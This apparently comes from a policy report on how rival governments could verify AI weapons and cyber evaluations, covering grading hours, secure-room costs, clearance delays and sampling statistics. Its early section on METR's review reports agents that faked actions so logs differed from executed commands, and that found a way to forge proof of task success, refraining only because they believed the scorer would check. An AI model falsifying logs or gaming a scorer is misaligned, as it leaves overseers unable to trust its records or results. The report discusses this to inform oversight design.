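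There was too much text for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day would need about six years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. One person could read the fifty chemistry answers in the earlier example in about two hours. People can grade written answers, but no panel could read the full records of tests in which a model acts for hours or days.

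The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's cyber filters interfered at first, so the company had to supply a version without them. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. On the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader objected that the method would fail catastrophically if models really were scheming together. METR had already said that a purely human investigation of that size would have been completely infeasible in the time.

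METR tried something like Choussat and Khoja's plan, in which inspectors would read a rival laboratory's records with the help of AI agents. METR's host was willing, but METR had to rely on the host's own model. Rival inspectors would want to bring in their own model, and the host would want to know what information the model contained when they took it out.

In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had faked some of their own actions, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small experiments of this kind. The agents had also worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of success on any task. They didn't use it because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The scoring program would therefore have passed false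 answers that a person reading the transcript should have caught, even though cyber tests seem easy to mark by program because an attack either works or doesn't.

METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could publish. Its private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR stated at the top that, apart from cases it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers learn whether anything important is missing without learning what it is. But someone has to read both versions to make the statement, and two governments would probably disagree about what was important.

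METR also admitted to a pressure like an arbitrator's wish to be appointed again. Its reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their decisions while drafting and agreeing on redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers from a rival state would feel the opposite pressure, because their government would be disappointed if they found nothing.

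Even this friendly review fell short of what METR thinks an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists running every model involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff, and searching the training data. At OpenAI the reviewers got most of the transcripts and the interviews. They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers, and the review didn't cover training. A rival would start from a weaker position on all four. It would probably get the first 285 transcripts and no second invitation, because the later visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill. An agreement between rival governments would have to include the right to ask for more and a sampling method that the host couldn't influence.

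The owner would also worry about how well visitors guard what they are given. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key to an AI company's models through a researcher's personal computing account. METR cut off the researcher's access, told the company, and found no sign that the thief had taken anything else. It has since tightened its rules about keeping its credentials and data on outside machines. METR noticed the theft because use of the models jumped, but copying fifty graded weapons answers would cause no such jump.

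## Budgets, clearance times and the supply of experts

Three reviewers could get through OpenAI's records in six days on site because AI agents did most of the reading. A panel that reads everything itself needs months. In the heaviest case, all 200 questions in the chemical weapons test need human graders. The model answers each question ten times, since its replies vary from one attempt to the next, and three graders mark every answer. If each reading takes 20 minutes, the total is

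200 × 10 × 3 × 20 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours

Five graders each reading six hours a day would need about 67 working days, or more than thirteen weeks. If only fifty questions need human graders, as in the earlier example, the work falls to 500 hours, or about 17 working days.

The 20 minutes per reading is a guess. A grader reads a 600-word answer in under two and a half minutes and spends the rest of the time on the rubric, the calculations and the doubtful steps. RAND's research assistants spent about five minutes on each biology answer, and at that speed the whole test would take 500 hours. But they weren't experts and the answers were weak. OpenAI's professionals needed over an hour for each comparison. At an hour per reading, the five graders would need 200 working days.

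The estimate also assumes that any grader can mark any answer. A joint panel with two graders from each rival and one neutral would probably want the neutral and one grader from each rival to read every answer. The neutral would then have to read all 2,000, which would take 667 hours, or 111 working days. If he read only the answers on which the other two disagreed, and they disagreed as often as the two Japanese physicians did, he would have about 490 to read and would need 27 days. Translation would add more work. A human translates perhaps 2,500 words a day, so putting 1.2 million words into Chinese or English would take 480 days, and a machine translation might hide the mistake a grader was supposed to catch.

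AI companies release models too quickly for a thirteen-week grading. Claude Mythos had a successor within about three months, so a grading of that length would have ended at about the time the successor arrived. The American order on classified cyber tests allows 30 days before release, or about 21 working days. If setting up the test and settling disputes take six of those days, the panel would need eight graders from each rival and eight neutrals to finish its reading in the other fifteen.

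### What the money buys

The reading itself is cheap. At the $60 an hour that RAND paid its assistants, 2,000 hours cost $120,000. Cleared weapons scientists would cost more, but even at $300 an hour the bill would be $600,000.

The secure room could easily cost more than the graders. American rules for a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room in which people may handle the most secret intelligence, cover alarms, radio shielding and protection against stray electronic signals. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, puts the cost of larger facilities at around $500 a square foot and says that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. On these figures, a suite of 1,500 square feet, with desks for five graders, a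 discussion room and a store, would cost between $525,000 and $1.5 million. Adamo Security, which builds such rooms, says even the smallest project very rarely gets from bidding to moving in within six months. Bryan Construction advertises four to six months for entitlement, design and construction, and contrasts this with a process of 18 to 24 months. Both firms have a commercial interest, so neither figure is a safe basis for a treaty deadline.

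These prices are for a room that one government trusts. According to Plante Moran, everyone who works on the construction has to be a US citizen, which would give Chinese officials a reason to avoid the finished building. The Americans have the same worry, because in the 1980s they found Soviet listening devices throughout the structure of their new embassy in Moscow, which Soviet workers had helped to build. Two rivals might do better with small rooms that they can take apart. According to Area Development, a secure facility can be as small as a shipping container, and a 40-foot container has about 320 square feet of floor. At $1,000 a square foot, three identical ones would cost a little under $1 million. The two governments could choose and dismantle them as they would copies of a warhead-measuring box, with the third as a spare.

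The IAEA's budget gives a better idea of what an inspectorate costs once managers, laboratories and equipment are included. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) assigns €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, 39 percent of the agency's operational regular budget. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That works out at about €12,000 for each day in the field, though the two figures come from different years and the budget figure leaves out voluntary contributions. The budget also covers much besides inspectors' time. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

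Five graders working for 67 days put in about 333 days in total. At the IAEA's rate, that would cost some €4 million, which is several times the graders' pay but little compared with the billions of dollars that companies spend on training the most advanced models. The demand on experts' time is more serious. An IAEA verification in the field takes fewer than five inspector-days on average, so one full grading takes as much time as about 70 verifications. Forty-two such gradings in a year would take as many days as all of the IAEA's fieldwork in 2023. CAISI had completed about that many evaluations by May 2026.

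Governments also limit the budgets of inspectorates. The IAEA's member states froze its regular budget at the 2025 level for 2026 and 2027, dropping a proposed 3.8 percent adjustment for prices, although the agency has more nuclear material to check every year. It had trouble paying its bills in 2023. A panel funded by only two states would be more vulnerable, because either could stop the work by paying late. Borrowing graders who keep their jobs at home, as ABACC does with inspectors, would keep fixed costs down, but each government would control when its experts were available.

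### Eight months for a clearance

Contractor employees in the United States currently wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to figures that officials gave an advisory committee and ClearanceJobs reported. Starting the case takes 20 days, the background investigation 97, and the decision on the investigators' findings 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. A panel that began vetting new people for Top Secret clearance on 1 January would be unlikely to grade its first answer before September.

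Other official figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but this covers only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, reports a government-wide figure of 205 days for the whole Top Secret process. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, whose cases differ from those of contractors. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment blog, reports that a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent. The wait may also grow. The Performance Accountability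 Council reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the spring quarter.

Clearance investigations cost little. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of them, lists prices from October 2026 of $5,890 for a standard Top Secret investigation and $6,361 for a faster one (DCSA 2025). Checks abroad, which scientists with foreign colleagues may well need, add $990. Continuous vetting, an automatic check of official records, then costs $83.40 a person each year. A government could therefore investigate fifty graders for about $295,000 and keep them under review for about $4,200 a year.

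The pool would be worth paying for, because the delay almost disappears for people the government has already vetted. The Performance Accountability Council reports that authorising such a person to move to a new post within the Department of War takes up to two days. Most new government workers also start after a preliminary check, before their investigation ends, but few security officials would accept that for someone about to spend weeks in a room with a rival's experts.

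### Reading a tenth of the answers

Most of the hours disappear if an autograder marks everything and people check some of its work. In this design, the enclave picks 200 of the 2,000 answers at random, and three graders mark each of them. That takes 200 hours, or about seven working days for the panel of five. If the graders overturn 20 of the 200 marks, the observed error rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent margin of

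1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 points either way. The autograder has probably mismarked between 120 and 280 of the 2,000 answers.

The governments can also use the sample to correct the overall pass rate. If the autograder passed 32 percent of all the answers, but wrongly passed 15 and wrongly failed five of the 200 in the sample, the net error is 10 in 200, or 5 points, and the corrected pass rate is 27 percent. If the governments have set the danger line at 30 percent, the true rate could still be on either side of it, because the margin of error is 4 points. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many answers, so the panel would have to read several hundred more when the result was close.

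Disputed cases add to the experts' workload. Each government could supply its own judge model, and the enclave would send people every answer on which the two disagree. If each model is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18 percent of the answers, or 360. Some of those will already be in the random sample, so people would read about 520 answers in total. Both models would be wrong on about 20 answers, which the comparison would not flag. The real number of shared errors would probably be higher, since two models trained on much the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes.

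| Design | Answers people read | Hours | Working days for five graders | Questions graders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mark everything, 20 minutes a reading | 2,000 | 2,000 | 67 | 200 |
| People mark everything, 5 minutes a reading | 2,000 | 500 | 17 | 200 |
| Random sample of answers | 200 | 200 | 7 | About 130 |
| All ten answers to 20 random questions | 200 | 200 | 7 | 20 |
| Random sample plus disputed answers | About 520 | About 520 | 17 | Up to about 190 |

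The last column is a problem for the evaluator. Since the model answers every question ten times, a random tenth of the answers includes at least one reply to about 65 percent of the questions, and a reply usually reveals the question. Drawing 20 questions at random and reading all ten answers to each would protect the other 180. But the estimate would be less precise, because an autograder that misjudges one answer to a question will often misjudge the other nine in the same way. If half of the variation in its errors comes from differences between questions, the margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 10.

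A random sample estimates the average well but often misses rare answers. If five of the 2,000 answers describe a complete, workable method that the autograder marked wrong because it isn't in the answer key, a sample of 200 would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, people would have to read about 900 answers, or 1,900 if there were only one such answer. Even if the graders find no mistakes in 200 answers, as many as 30 of the 2,000 could still be misgraded.

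In a weapons test, rare answers may matter more than the average, because someone who wants a weapon can ask again. A model that gives a working method on one attempt in ten has about a 65 percent chance of giving at least one over ten attempts, although the person asking still has to recognise it. The governments could select some answers deliberately instead of at random, such as every reply to the twenty most serious questions. This would add at most 200 hours, but it would show the rival's graders the questions the evaluator least wants them to see.

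### Who could do the marking

A grader has to know the subject, hold a clearance and be acceptable to the other government. Each condition makes the others harder to meet. People who know why a production step fails have often learned it in a weapons programme, the background the rival will object to. Even proposing them is risky, because a hostile intelligence service can learn from a list of names who knows what. Neither government appears to publish a count of its suitable experts.

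Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the bodies that know how to test models have little power and powerful bodies have little testing experience. This gap also affects the supply of graders.

| Institution | What it could supply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | The government's largest group of model testers | Knows models better than weapons; voluntary agreements only |
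| National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories (US) | Nuclear specialists who have tested models in a top-secret setting since 2024 | Work on weapons aimed at China; bound by the law on Restricted Data |
| National Security Agency (US) | Experts on cyberattacks | An intelligence agency |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Model testers who have published a risk framework | No apparent links to classified testing |
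| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (China) | AI researchers | Under American trade restrictions since 2025 |
| Ministry of State Security and the army (China) | Cyber and security expertise | Intelligence and military bodies |

China's AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts present abroad as the counterpart of institutes like CAISI, is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself. Asia Society adds that Chinese technical institutes don't seem to have the ties to biosecurity and security bodies they would need to test models under classified conditions. China certainly has chemists and biologists who could grade the answers, but no civilian institution has an obvious mandate to nominate them. The nominations might therefore come from the army or the Ministry of State Security, and Washington would probably reject them.

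Domestic politics also reduces the supply of experts. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. If experience at an AI company rules people out, CAISI loses many of those who understand the models best. American officials, including CAISI's, have also had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers, according to Asia Society, so neither side knows much about which of the other's experts it would accept.

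Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain such knowledge. It is more cautious about cyber because of American complaints about Chinese hacking. However, biological and chemical weapons experts are scarce, while cyber experts are comparatively easy to find outside government.

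Graders from neutral countries are even harder to clear. The United States generally gives clearances only to its citizens, though in rare cases it gives foreigners a limited authorisation up to Secret level. It can also accept clearances granted by a foreign government with which it has a security agreement. But China would probably not see a country with such an agreement as neutral, and the United States would worry about one that had a similar arrangement with China.

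### Careers after the grading room

Americans who receive a clearance sign a lifelong agreement not to reveal classified information. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also let officials review what they write before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, from a book about Vietnam that he had published without review. The government didn't have to show that the book contained secrets. China's secrecy law, revised in 2024, restricts the jobs people may take and their travel abroad for a period after they leave secret work. A Chinese grader who had finished one test might need permission to attend a conference, let alone join a second panel in a neutral country.

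Weapons scientists in government service already live with such rules. The rules would be a heavy burden for university chemists, who may be the experts a rival would accept most readily. Suppose a chemist reads 1,200 answers on the panel, one of which contains an unusual reaction, and two years later her own laboratory finds something similar. She can't prove that she didn't get the idea from the rival's model. Officials can check her manuscript against the answers only if someone has kept them, and both governments wanted them destroyed. An encrypted copy in an enclave could be used only to check whether the manuscript resembles anything she read, but both governments would have to keep the machine running and trust it for as long as she published. She may simply avoid the subject, which is a loss if she was one of the few people working on it.

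Younger scientists have the most to lose, because they need publications to get a post. The governments could offset some of this with good pay, fixed terms and a guaranteed job afterwards. Retired weapons scientists have the least to lose, and continuous vetting would keep them available for less than $100 a year each. They could mark answers about established methods as well as anyone, but would be less likely to recognise a route that relies on equipment introduced after they left the laboratory.
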